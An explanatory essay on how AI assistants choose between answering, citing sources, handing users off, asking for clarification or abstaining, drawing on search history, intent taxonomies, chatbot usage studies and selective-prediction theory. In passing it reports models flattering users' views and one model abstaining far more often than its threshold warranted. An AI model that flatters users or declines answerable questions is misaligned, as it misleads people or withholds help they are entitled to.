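# When an AI assistant should answer, point to sources or hand the user on

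## What can an assistant do with a request besides answer it?

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and responds to them. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are assistants, and Google Search is increasingly one too. Google's *A new era for AI Search* (2026) reports that AI Mode, the conversational form of Search, passed one billion monthly users within a year of its debut. An assistant can do other things with a request besides answer it, and for some requests an answer is the wrong choice, though people tend to judge assistants by whether their answers are correct. The rule by which a system chooses what to do is its *response policy*. Developers may write the rule down, or the system may learn it in training.

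If a cook who has run out of molasses asks what to use instead, the assistant can simply write "brown sugar". This is a *synthesized answer*, meaning text that the system writes itself, from its training, from web pages it has just retrieved, or from both. A tenant who asks how long a landlord may keep a deposit might be better off with the relevant paragraph of the statute and a link to the rest. This is *deferring to sources*, which means giving links, quotations or documents as the main response so that the user reads the original. The statute is also a *primary source*, meaning the document or body with first-hand authority on the matter.

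Someone who wants a table for four on Friday needs a booking, which a written answer can't provide. The assistant can make a *hand-off*, passing the user to a website, tool or person that can finish the task. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that, depending on the provider, users either complete a reservation inside ChatGPT or continue with the reservation service. If an OpenTable or Yelp booking requires a credit card, the user goes to OpenTable. Google has announced that it will phone home repair, beauty and pet care businesses on the user's behalf.

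Some requests have more than one reading. "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" has two correct answers, Merry Clayton for the recording and Lisa Fischer for the tour. The assistant can guess, give both names or ask which one the user means. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to choose among these options. It receives a numerical penalty for asking and another for every word it generates, and training rewards accuracy minus those penalties. Under this scheme, a clarifying question is hardly justified for two singers, since naming both takes only a few extra words, but it might be for a request with a dozen readings.

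The remaining option is *abstention*, which means declining to answer, whether or not the assistant offers anything else. If a user asks what the neighbours paid for their house in 1962, an assistant with no record of the sale can reply that it does not know. If it also links to the land registry, it has both abstained and deferred to a source.

By default, language models rarely ask for clarification or abstain. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on real Google searches, including the Gimme Shelter question. The models seldom did either, although more than half of the 1,832 questions were ambiguous. These were older and mostly small models, so the result is weak evidence about current products. The experiment better shows why asking and abstaining are separate options. When the researchers supplied the intended reading, the accuracy of Gemini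 2.5 Flash rose from 59.1% to 68.7%, while that of the much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 33.1% to 33.7%. The small model mostly lacked the facts, so a clarifying question would have added a turn and barely improved its accuracy. One of the prompts in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) makes this a rule, telling the model to answer an ambiguous question directly unless it can reliably give a different answer for another reading.

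Researchers define abstention differently. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) counts any reply that "refuses, defers, or states inability to answer", and for ambiguous questions it also counts a request for clarification. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an assistant abstains only if it stops searching and states that the question is unanswerable. Expressing doubt but continuing to search does not count.

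The word "defer" causes the most confusion. In machine learning, *learning to defer* means training a model to hand some inputs to another decision-maker, usually a person. This is a kind of hand-off. An assistant that defers to sources shows the user documents and leaves the user to decide. The two have almost nothing in common, so "deferring to sources" should always be written in full.

Actual responses mix these options. An answer with citations is still a synthesized answer, because the user reads the generated text, but it also partly defers to sources. An *AI Overview*, the generated summary that Google places on some search results pages, may answer a medical question and also advise the user to see an expert. So the choice is often about what to put first and what to leave out.

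Most of Google's recent changes are of this kind. In August 2026 Kerns (2026) reported in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* that some desktop searches now open with a fully expanded AI Overview and a box for follow-up questions, both above the websites. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses* that in October Google moved the links inside its generated responses higher up. On 4 December Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode Navigational Site Feature* that AI Mode answers a search for "Apple" with a card linking to the website, much like the top listing in an ordinary search, sometimes followed by generated text. Rajan Patel, Google's vice president of engineering for Search, told Schwartz that Google intended to show further context below the card and that the bare card might be "a bug or just some non-determinism",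 though the card alone would better serve a user who only wanted Apple's website.

### From ranked links to written answers

Search engines at first returned only a ranked list of links. AltaVista was the first to add direct answers, in 2002, according to Search Engine Watch's *Many MSN Direct Answers Now Online*, and Ask Jeeves, Yahoo, Google and AOL followed. MSN Search used Microsoft's Encarta encyclopedia to answer questions such as what the capital of Canada is or how many calories are in a strawberry.

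These boxes took a lot of manual work. Information Today reported that human editors compiled Ask Jeeves's store of questions and answer links. A decade after AltaVista, people at Microsoft were still researching and writing Bing's direct answers by hand. *A Hybrid Approach to Direct Search Answers* (Knies, 2012) gives the example of a search for "mother's day", which returned that year's date in bold. Only the most popular queries were worth this effort, and about half of all queries are unique.

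In *Direct Answers for Search Queries in the Long Tail*, Bernstein, Teevan and colleagues (2012) tried to extend direct answers to rare queries, such as one about the normal body temperature of a dog. They started with more than 75 million search trails from a week of browsing records. They kept pages where at least 30% of the visits from search ended the session, because people who stopped at a page had probably found what they needed. They also required at least 1% of the clicks to come from queries containing a question word. Paid online workers then copied the relevant text from each page, edited it and gave it a title, at a cost of about 45 cents per answer.

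The question-word filter removed pages like Pandora, the internet radio site. People who search for "pandora" want to listen to music, but they also stop at the page they click, so their browsing record alone looks just like that of someone who has found a fact.

Of the 120 finished answers, 68.3% were fully correct and 13.3% had a major error. The researchers then showed 361 people at Microsoft result pages with and without the answers and asked for ratings on a seven-point scale. Where the links were good, adding an answer raised agreement that the page held everything they needed without a click from 4.10 to 5.06. Where the links were deliberately poor, it rose from 2.66 to 4.54. Ratings of the page's usefulness rose only from 5.54 to 5.81 when the links were good. So the answers mainly saved clicks, and they improved the page a great deal only when the links were bad. Participants also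 had to invent a reason for each search, so their ratings are a rough guide to how people with a real need would respond. Bernstein and colleagues were uneasy that the answers looked authoritative even when wrong and that they took visits from the pages that supplied their text.

Google's *featured snippets*, introduced in January 2014, are passages that software extracts from a web page and places above the link to it. Google explained in a blog post that it does not mean them to be a user's only source of information, and gave an example that shows why. For some time, a search for how the Romans told time at night returned a snippet about sundials, which are useless in the dark. Many pages connected Romans with sundials, but too few discussed the night for the system to return anything more specific with confidence. The page behind the snippet did explain that the Romans used water clocks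 at night, but users had to click the link to find that out. For searches about call forwarding, where the steps depend on the phone company, Google let users pick their carrier, which amounts to asking a clarifying question.

None of these methods could combine several pages into a new text. Bernstein's workers judged that 22% of the needs in the sample called for that sort of summary, and the researchers left them for later. Language models made such summaries easy to produce. By October 2023 Google was testing generated answers under the name Search Generative Experience, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative Experience Gains "Supportive" Links In About This Result* (2023). Chatbots could already write, and in 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT web search, with a button under the response that opens a list of references, according to its launch post. In May 2026 Google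 redesigned its search box to handle the longer queries that people bring to chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *Google Revamps Search for AI Era, Debuts Coding Tools* (2026).

### How a search-connected assistant works

A language model can write from its training alone. A search-connected assistant can also query a search engine, read the results and write from them, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation*.

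An assistant first interprets the request, usually by rewriting it. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after processing the results, for something narrower such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". Google's *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search* describes sending several related queries at once, which Google calls *query fan-out*. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds becomes separate searches for herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals and preventing weeds.

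Rewriting a query commits the system to a reading of the request, so the response policy already matters at this point. The experimental system in *CIR at iKAT SCAI 2026* (2026) makes this step explicit. After rewriting the query, it runs a yes-or-no test of whether the request needs clarification. If it does, the system responds only with a question to the user. If not, it retrieves passages and writes an answer of at most 250 tokens (word fragments), under an instruction never to answer from its own knowledge.

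Most commercial assistants have more latitude and must also choose whether to search. *Web search tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation, lists what prompts Claude to search: recent events, current prices and scores, facts about people or companies that may have changed, and explicit requests to look something up. Claude answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge, such as mathematics, or asks for creative writing. Developers can shift this balance through their instructions. Choosing whether to search differs from choosing between answering and deferring to sources, because the assistant normally writes a synthesized answer either way and searching changes the material it draws on.

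The next step is retrieval, which may take several rounds. OpenAI's developer guide lists three actions available to its reasoning models: running a search, opening a page and searching within that page. After retrieval, the assistant can decide again how to respond, with much better information. If the pages are thin or contradict one another, it has a reason to abstain. If one is a clear official document that needs no paraphrase, it can link to the document, and if the best result is a booking form, it can send the user there.

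If the system does write an answer, it attaches citations to specific parts of the text. In Anthropic's example, the response gives the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth date and birthplace, Petoskey, Michigan, and links the sentence to Wikipedia with a quoted passage. The part of the passage printed in the example includes the date but not the town, so a reader who wants to check the town has to open the page. OpenAI notes that citations show only the most relevant references, and that the full list of URLs the model consulted is often longer. Even at this last step, the policy has to cover how much to write, which sources to show and where to put them.

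Users also have some control. When ChatGPT's search launched, InfoQ (2024) reported that users could press a button to force a web search. Google does not let users switch off AI Overviews, but they can use a Web filter to see only links, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*.

### Three reasons not to answer

The obvious reason not to answer is that the answer may be wrong, as with the sundials. *Selective prediction*, the theory of predictors that can decline to answer some inputs, covers this case. A better model or better retrieval helps. Without those, the system can decline to answer when its confidence is low.

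A correct answer may also serve the user less well than its source would. Suppose the assistant correctly tells the tenant that the landlord has thirty days to return the deposit. If the tenant has to argue the point, they will need to read the law itself, including its exceptions, and have something to show the landlord.

A user may want something other than text. The *intent* of a request is what the user is trying to achieve with it, and the words may not reveal it. Most people who type "Pandora" want the radio service, though the word could also begin a question about Greek myth. People who search for "new york times" click through to the newspaper's site and then to an article. Andrei Broder, whose classes of intent are the usual starting point for this problem, called such searches navigational.

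More accurate models reduce the risk of error, but they don't help when the user needs something other than an answer. For example, a user who wants to play music on Pandora can't do so with a description of the service, even a flawless one. A response policy therefore can't be based solely on how likely an answer is to be correct, however well that is measured. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) treats the two matters separately, with a fallback to links when confidence is low and hyperlinks where the user may want to finish a task on a website.

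The discussion below leaves out refusals of dangerous requests. An assistant that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may have a correct answer, and the user may want text, but it declines because of what someone could do with the answer. In deployed systems, safety rules can overlap with rules about when to answer. Google lists its safety guardrails separately from its rules for when an AI Overview appears, but the rules for AI Overviews also aim to keep the summaries away from dangerous topics.

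## Does the user want to read, to reach a site or to get something done?

The usual classes of intent come from Broder's *A taxonomy of web search* (2002), a short paper based on data from AltaVista. Broder argued that people who search the web often want something other than information. He was objecting to textbooks on information retrieval (the study of how to find documents in a collection), which assumed that people type queries because they lack some information. He sorted queries into three classes by what the user is trying to do.

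A user makes a *navigational* query to reach a particular site that they have in mind or assume exists. Broder's examples include "Greyhound Bus", "compaq" and "Don Knuth", the last for the computer scientist's home page at Stanford. Such a query usually has one right result, or a few equivalent ones. A user who searches for "haaretz", an Israeli newspaper, might want the Hebrew edition, the English edition or the American mirror. A list of Israeli newspapers might be acceptable, but the user would need one more click to reach the site.

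A user who makes an *informational* query wants information that they assume is on one or more web pages, and expects only to read it. These queries can be narrow, like "Scoville heat units", or broad, like "cars".

A user who makes a *transactional* query wants to reach a site and do something more there, such as shop, download a file or find a game server. Broder thought evaluators could hardly grade results for these queries beyond "appropriate" or "not appropriate", because search engines usually had no data on the price of the goods or the speed of the service.

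An assistant should hand the user on when a request is navigational or transactional. It has to choose between writing an answer and showing sources only when the request is informational, so it matters how many requests are informational.

Broder estimated the share of each type of query in two ways. Between June and November 2001, AltaVista showed a pop-up survey to random users. About 10% responded, which gave 3,190 valid returns. In the survey, 24.5% said they wanted a specific website they already had in mind. Broder couldn't find a simple question to separate transactional from informational queries, so he counted the people who were shopping on the web or downloading something. This put the transactional share at 22% or more. He then read 200 queries alongside the users' descriptions of what they were looking for and raised the estimate to 36%, which left about 39% for informational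 queries.

He also took 1,000 random queries from AltaVista's log, removed those that were sexual or not in English, and inspected the first 400 of the rest. He judged 20% to be navigational and 30% transactional, and assumed that whatever remained was informational, which he put at 48%. (The published figures add up to 98%.)

Neither estimate is reliable. The survey covered only people who respond to pop-ups, and they were not typical of users, since under 1% of the survey's queries had sexual content, compared with about 12% in the log. The log shows only what people typed, and Broder warned that nobody can infer intent from a query with certainty. He called the attempt "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess".

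### Why the counts disagree

*Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries* (Jansen, Booth and Spink, 2008) presents a program that classified more than 1.5 million queries from several hundred thousand users. It labelled over 80% of them informational, twice the share in Broder's survey, and about 10% each navigational and transactional.

Much of the gap probably comes from the information each method used. Broder got his 36% for transactional queries by reading people's explanations. Someone who types the name of a song may want to download it, and will say so if asked, but the query contains only the name. If the log has no sign of the download, a program working from it has no way to tell the query from an informational one. The same effect appears in Broder's own paper, where the informational share is nine points higher in the log than in the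 survey. The studies also date from different years, and in 2001 more than a fifth of the survey's respondents were trying to download a file.

The program was also wrong fairly often, matching Jansen and colleagues' hand coding on 74% of 400 queries. If 80% of queries really were informational, labeling every query "informational" would have scored higher. But Jansen and colleagues point out that Broder never described how he classified his queries, so his numbers shouldn't be treated as the correct ones either.

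Jansen and colleagues found that intent was vague or multiple in the queries where the hand coding and the program disagreed. They concluded that a search engine should assign probabilities to several intents instead of picking one label, advice that is more useful for a response policy than any of the percentages.

The informational class also includes people who want different things. According to *An Intent Taxonomy of Legal Case Retrieval* (2023), Rose and Levinson (2004) refined Broder's scheme by asking why people search. *ORCAS-I* (2022), a collection of queries labelled by intent, splits informational queries into *factual* ones, where the user wants a specific piece of information, and *instrumental* ones, where the user wants to find out what to do or how to do it. Almost 15% of respondents to Broder's survey wanted a collection of links on their topic, so an assistant that gave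 them only prose would misread their request.

### What people bring to a chatbot

All of Broder's classes end at a website, but a chatbot can also translate a letter or write a poem without one. In *Rethinking Search Intent*, Lichtenegger, Urman and Hannák (2025) tested how well the classes still fit people's requests. They asked 82 people to look through their histories and describe their last three search engine sessions and last three chatbot sessions. In the preliminary results, informational requests dominated both sets of 246 sessions, and navigational requests were nearly absent from the chatbot sessions. Some chatbot users wanted a task done, which fitted none of the three classes. Lichtenegger and colleagues proposed sorting requests into knowledge, solutions and resources. "Resources" merges Broder's navigational and transactional classes and covers sites, tools, services and actions.

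Chirag Shah and colleagues started from logs of Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and arrived at five user intents. *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024) lists them as information retrieval, problem solving, learning, content creation and leisure. Only two people checked the list, by discussing 30 conversation segments, and outsiders can't access the logs, according to *Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024). Wang and colleagues then tried the list on public ChatGPT conversations, extended it, and tested the result in a survey of 411 people.

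In *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025) propose a much finer scheme, with 57 request types grouped into 14 strategies and six modes. Four of the modes cover finding information, digesting it, acting on it and making new content. The other two are social talk and talk about the conversation itself, such as correcting the assistant. They built the scheme on 899 public chatbot conversations and tested it on another 294. All 1,247 user turns in the test fitted somewhere, but this is limited evidence of the scheme's coverage because it has a category for uninterpretable messages and a single author did the labelling.

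Shelby and colleagues classify only what the user visibly asks for, which avoids Broder's wild guess about the user's purpose. Their taxonomy treats two people who ask for a summary of a contract alike, even if one wants to sign it and the other wants to get out of it.

The best evidence on how often people do each of these things concerns ChatGPT. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify a representative sample of conversations. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations and classifies 49% of messages as *Asking*, 40% as *Doing* and 11% as *Expressing*. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines Asking as seeking information or clarification, Doing as wanting an output or a task performed,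 and Expressing as sharing views or feelings without wanting either. Doing is much broader than Broder's transactions because it includes tasks such as drafting an email, which don't require the user to leave the chat. The 40% is therefore not an estimate of how often an assistant should hand people on.

Later data fit this picture only in part. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that Asking remains the largest category outside work, while Doing is more than twice as common at work as elsewhere. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. Over three years, the share of Doing did not grow, while Expressing rose from a few percent of conversations to about 20% or more in all four countries. The donors were online gig workers,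 so they don't represent their countries, but a policy designed only for questions and tasks would not cover a good part of what they wrote.

Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WildSEEK*, trained classifiers on 3,077 hand-labelled queries and ran them over 1.8 million prompts from four collections. Information seeking averaged 40%, but the share depended on how the prompts were gathered, much as it had for Broder. It reached 74% where survey participants chose up to ten of their own prompts to donate. About 60% of the information-seeking prompts were *analytical*: a response needs interpretation, comparison or judgement, as with a question about the pros and cons of living in the capital of France. The rest were *factoid* prompts, which a single verifiable source could satisfy, such as "What is the capital of France?"

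Even a complete log doesn't record the task behind a question. For *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions*, Kilian and Elsweiler (2026) interviewed eight information clerks at Munich Airport, who learn about the task by talking to the person and had more than 120 years of combined experience at the desk. From the interviews, held in the winter of 2016–17, they extracted 720 requests and sorted them into 20 categories with 86 sub-categories. The names describe what the answer does for the task, such as "required action(s)". An outside assessor sorted 147 of the requests and agreed closely with the original sorting, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

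These are clerks' recollections from before modern chatbots, so they don't show how common each request is now. They are good evidence that people can use the same words for different tasks. Some people who ask "Where is ...?" want a location, and others want directions. A traveller who is told "Terminal 2" may still not know how to get there.

What the user was doing just before the request may help show which of these they want. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *The New Shape of Search*, studied a panel of people in the United States and Britain who let software record their browsing and their use of standalone assistants, mostly ChatGPT and Gemini, during February 2026. Iannelli and Ai counted a new session after every 30-minute pause. In 34.1% of the sessions with an assistant, the software recorded no other web activity. Other web activity came only before the assistant was used in 18.3% of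 these sessions, only after in 10.5%, and both before and after or between uses in 37.1%.

Iannelli and Ai then examined the same people's ordinary searches. People visited content pages more often after a search (60.2% of sessions) than before it (46.7%), but more often before using an assistant (45.5%) than after (38.9%). This suggests that people have often read something before they come to an assistant, in which case a link to the same page is of little use.

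The reversal appeared again in March and held in both countries. The 34.1% figure is less reliable because it differed between the United States (50.9%) and Britain (20.7%) and changes with the length of pause that ends a session. The software did not record phone apps, and without the text of the conversations, a user who visited no websites during a session could have been satisfied or given up. Both authors work at the company Scrunch AI and do not disclose the size of the panel. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent support for the view that people use assistants alongside browsing. After people adopted chatbots, they visited a wider range of websites, and their use of search rose briefly.

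### From intent to response

The table below pairs intents from these schemes with the response an assistant should put first. The pairings follow from the definitions, and none of these studies tested them.

| What the user wants | Example | What to put first |
|---|---|---|
| To reach a known site | "american airlines home" | Hand-off: the link, with little or no text |
| To get a particular document | A named statute or paper | Deferring to sources: the document itself |
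| To learn a fact | "Scoville heat units" | A short synthesized answer with its source |
| To find out how to do something | Calculating VAT in the Philippines | Synthesized steps, with a link to the official rules |
| To compare or judge | The pros and cons of living in France | A longer synthesized answer, with sources for disputed points |
| To look around a topic | "cars" | Deferring to sources: a selection of links |
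| To complete a transaction | Booking a hotel in San Francisco | Hand-off to a site or tool that can do it |
| To have text written or changed | Translating a letter | The text itself |
| To talk | A bad day at work | A conversational reply, usually without a search |

Real requests often belong in several rows. In 2002, Broder suggested that a search engine could respond to the query "San Francisco" with direct links to a hotel reservation page, a map and a weather service. This would cover several needs without guessing which one the user had.

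Broder gave Compaq's website as the probable target of the query "compaq". When someone types only a company's name into a search box, it still makes sense to put the link to its site first, as Google's AI Mode does for "Apple". But "national car rental", another of his navigational examples, could come from a customer of the firm National or from someone who wants to hire a car and has no firm in mind. An investor might type a company's name to find out why its shares fell.

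People hardly ever use chatbots to navigate, so a company name typed into a chatbot is weaker evidence that the user wants the website than the same name typed into a search engine. If the previous message was about share prices, the name is hardly evidence at all. The assistant can still put a link above a short description, since the link takes up only one line and barely gets in the way of a user who wanted the description.

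A user who types "passport renewal" may want the application form, the list of documents, the fee or the waiting time. Suppose half of these users want the form and the rest are split evenly among the other three. A synthesized answer about the documents then serves a sixth of them. The passport office's page can serve nearly all of them, because it is where people apply and the primary source on the requirements. So the link should come first, perhaps with the fee and the documents underneath.

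The page has to belong to the right government, however. An assistant can guess from the user's location, but a Brazilian living in Lisbon doesn't renew a passport with the Portuguese authorities. If the conversation doesn't make the country clear, it's a good idea to ask.

Someone who asks for a named paper, such as Broder's paper on web search, is making what librarians and retrieval researchers call a known-item search, which Broder counted as navigational. The user asked for the document rather than a summary, so the assistant should put the document first. As with "haaretz", more than one copy may be right, and a reader without a journal subscription needs the free one. A sentence identifying the paper helps the user notice if it is the wrong one.

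There is less reason to give a link if the user has just been reading the paper, and Iannelli and Ai's results make this quite plausible in a chatbot. If the request includes a word like "explain" or "summarise", the user usually wants an answer rather than a link. Without such a word, the link is the safer choice, since the user can ask for a summary in the next message.

By contrast, a user who asks for a product comparison wants someone else to do the comparing, which a list of ten shops doesn't do. This applies to two of the nine intents into which *Search Arena* (Miroyan et al., 2025) sorts requests to search-connected assistants. It classes "Best laptop for machine learning under $1500" as a recommendation. A request to weigh two particular laptops would be closer to its "analysis", which *Synthetic Sources* (2026) describes as a reasoned judgement that often draws on many sources.

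Shopping also falls into more than one of Broder's classes. He treated shopping on the web as transactional, but shopping for something to buy elsewhere as probably informational. The laptop question could come from someone ready to buy now or someone who will buy next spring. A written comparison, with links to the tests behind it and then to places that sell each model, works for both. Whether the assistant should also make the purchase is a separate decision.

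### What intent leaves open

An assistant can use the user's intent to choose what kind of response to lead with, but not to judge whether its answer would be any good. One of the real queries in WildSEEK is "If I am allergic to azithromycin, can I take amoxicillin?" Ceron and colleagues class it as factoid, so by the table it should get a short answer with a source. But the query would get the same label whether the model knew pharmacology well or mixed up the two drugs, and the label contains no information about the patient's other allergies.

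Ceron and colleagues tested three widely used models, with and without web search, and found that failure rates were mostly higher for analytical queries than for factoid ones. The most common faults were flattering the user's views, encouraging too much reliance on the response, assuming an American setting and handling vulnerable people badly. Web search did not consistently help. Analytical requests still have the strongest case for a synthesized answer, because a single page is least likely to be enough, even though models tend to answer them worse. Over a third of the information-seeking queries also concerned risk-sensitive matters such as health, money or law, where a bad answer can do real damage.

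## How sure must a system be before it answers?

A patient who is allergic to azithromycin and asks about amoxicillin wants a short factual answer. Whether the assistant should give one depends on how likely it is to be right and how much damage a mistake would do. If it is 90% likely to be right about the year a film came out, it should probably just give the year. For the drug question, 90% is poor, since one patient in ten would get wrong advice about a medicine.

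In 1970, Chao K. Chow published a general numerical rule for when a machine that recognises characters should name a letter and when it should reject the character.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and declining to answer costs d, which lies between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that the answer is right. If the system answers, it pays 1 with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. If it declines, it pays d for certain. Answering is cheaper when 1 − p < d, which rearranges to:

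p > 1 − d

The system should answer only when its confidence is above the *threshold* 1 − d, where d is how bad declining is relative to an error. If declining is a tenth as bad as an error, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If declining is half as bad, the threshold drops to 50%.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule for when some errors are worse than others. The system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and declines if that loss is greater than d. If the loss equals d, answering and declining are equally good.

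Some recent tests of language models build the same rule into their scoring. In *Answer or Abstain* (2026), a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the threshold the tester wants. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model gains by answering only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), with a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85, so the expected score for answering is p − 0.85, where p is the probability that the answer is right. Both schemes apply Chow's rule with d equal to one minus the threshold, but on different point scales.

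Telling a model about the penalty does not make it follow the rule. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the stated penalty rose, even where abstaining was clearly better, and that telling them to decide based on their own confidence barely changed this. Models can also abstain too often. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items at a threshold of 10%, where it should have answered almost anything it had a decent guess at. In other tests the paper reviews, explicitly inviting models to say "I don't know" changed their behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may do better, but developers shouldn't assume that describing the stakes in a prompt sets the threshold.

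Alternatively, the system can apply the threshold outside the model. It gives each answer a *confidence score*, a number meant to rank answers by how likely they are to be right, and a separate step compares the score with the threshold. Chow's rule requires the score to be the actual probability that the answer is right, which is harder to get than a good ranking.

### Coverage and selective risk

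Chow's rule deals with one request at a time, while whoever runs an assistant also wants to know how it does over all of them. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a system that can decline as a pair of functions. The predictor f produces an answer f(x) for each input x, and the selection function g determines whether the system gives it, with g(x) = 1 for answering and g(x) = 0 for declining. Two numbers then summarise its performance:

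coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Here y is the correct answer, ℓ is the loss (in the simplest case, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one), and E is the average over the requests the system will receive. Coverage is the share of requests the system answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 requests. It is 95% likely to be right on each of 500 of them, 80% on each of another 300 and 50% on each of the last 200.

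| Threshold | Requests answered | Expected wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 185 | 100% | 18.5% |
| 0.75 | 800 | 85 | 80% | 10.6% |
| 0.90 | 500 | 25 | 50% | 5.0% |

Going from no threshold to 0.90 removes 160 wrong answers, but it also withholds 340 right ones. Abstaining usually loses some right answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) measured this loss for a model trained with a penalty for errors equal to the reward for right answers. The model abstained on 154 difficult problems from MATH, a set of mathematics questions. A version trained without the penalty, which had no reason to abstain, got 33.6% of those problems right and 65.1% wrong. Abstaining was still the better choice under that penalty, since the penalties for wrong answers would have outweighed the rewards for right ones.

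The trade-off also depends on how well the confidence score ranks the answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, tried two scores on the same image classifier. When it answered 60% of the time, its error rate was 10% with one score and more than 20% with the other.

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied how low the risk can go in an idealised case without noise, where some rule in a known set of candidates labels every input correctly. A cautious learner can avoid all mistakes by keeping every candidate that fits its training examples and answering only where they all agree. If the set of candidates is finite, the learner's coverage approaches 100% as the examples accumulate. This may not happen with an infinite set. For classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary, they constructed inputs on which any learner that guarantees zero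 errors has to decline everything.

That is a worst case, and they also found milder distributions on which the cautious learner keeps good coverage. Language models don't fit the noise-free setting anyway. But requiring very low risk can greatly reduce coverage on ordinary data too. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, Geifman and El-Yaniv's classifier could answer about 60% of the time with a 10% limit on errors, but only 21% of the time with a 2% limit.

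### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

An operator that knows the highest error rate it will accept can use test questions to estimate the right threshold. It marks the system's answers and picks the loosest threshold at which few enough of the accepted answers are wrong. The error rate in the sample may be lower than the true rate by chance, though. A system that makes no errors in 100 accepted answers could easily have a true error rate of 2%.

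Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm allows for the possibility that a sample contains unusually few errors by chance. The operator sets a maximum selective risk, r*, and a small probability of failure, δ. The algorithm sorts a sample of labelled examples by confidence, tries a threshold in the middle and counts the errors among the accepted examples. From that count it calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. If the true rate were above this bound, so few errors would be unlikely. If the bound is below r*, the algorithm tries a looser threshold, and if not, a stricter one. Each step halves the search range, so a sample of 5,000 needs only 13 steps. The algorithm divides δ equally among the steps, which keeps the chance of any bound failing below δ.

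A hundred accepted answers give only a loose bound on a system's error rate. If a single threshold is fixed in advance and none of the 100 answers is wrong, the true error rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. If five are wrong, it is below about 10%, twice the observed rate. An operator who wants to guarantee a rate below 1% at the same confidence needs several hundred accepted answers, even if none of them is wrong.

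The method worked well when it had plenty of labelled images. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, asking for an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% confidence. They counted a prediction as right if the correct label was among the classifier's five best guesses. The system answered for 59% of new images and was wrong on 1.9% of the ones it answered.

Formally, the guarantee is that the probability of a selective risk above r* is less than δ. The probability concerns the draw of the labelled sample, and the guarantee depends on several conditions:

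- The labelled examples have to be independent draws from the same distribution as the requests the system will meet. An assistant calibrated on last spring's questions has no guarantee for an election week.
- The system has to stay the same. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which gives such a guarantee for answers to mathematics problems, applies it to the "complete frozen pipeline". A search-connected assistant changes whenever its model, its index or the web does.
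- The confidence score has to be reasonable. The bound is valid for any score, but Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that with a badly skewed one it can end up far above the target.

Even when all this holds, the guarantee covers only the average. Suppose an assistant answers 900 questions about films and gets 1% wrong, and answers 100 about medicines and gets 10% wrong. It has made 19 errors in 1,000 answers, which meets a 2% target despite the high error rate on medicines. An operator can calibrate the assistant separately for medical questions, but needs enough labelled examples to do so.

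Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) apply the same kind of guarantee to language models in *COIN*. They generate an answer to each calibration question, mark it as right or wrong, and choose the loosest threshold whose upper bound on the error rate stays below the target. Marking is easy for trivia with a reference answer, but for an open question about tenancy law, someone has to decide what counts as right.

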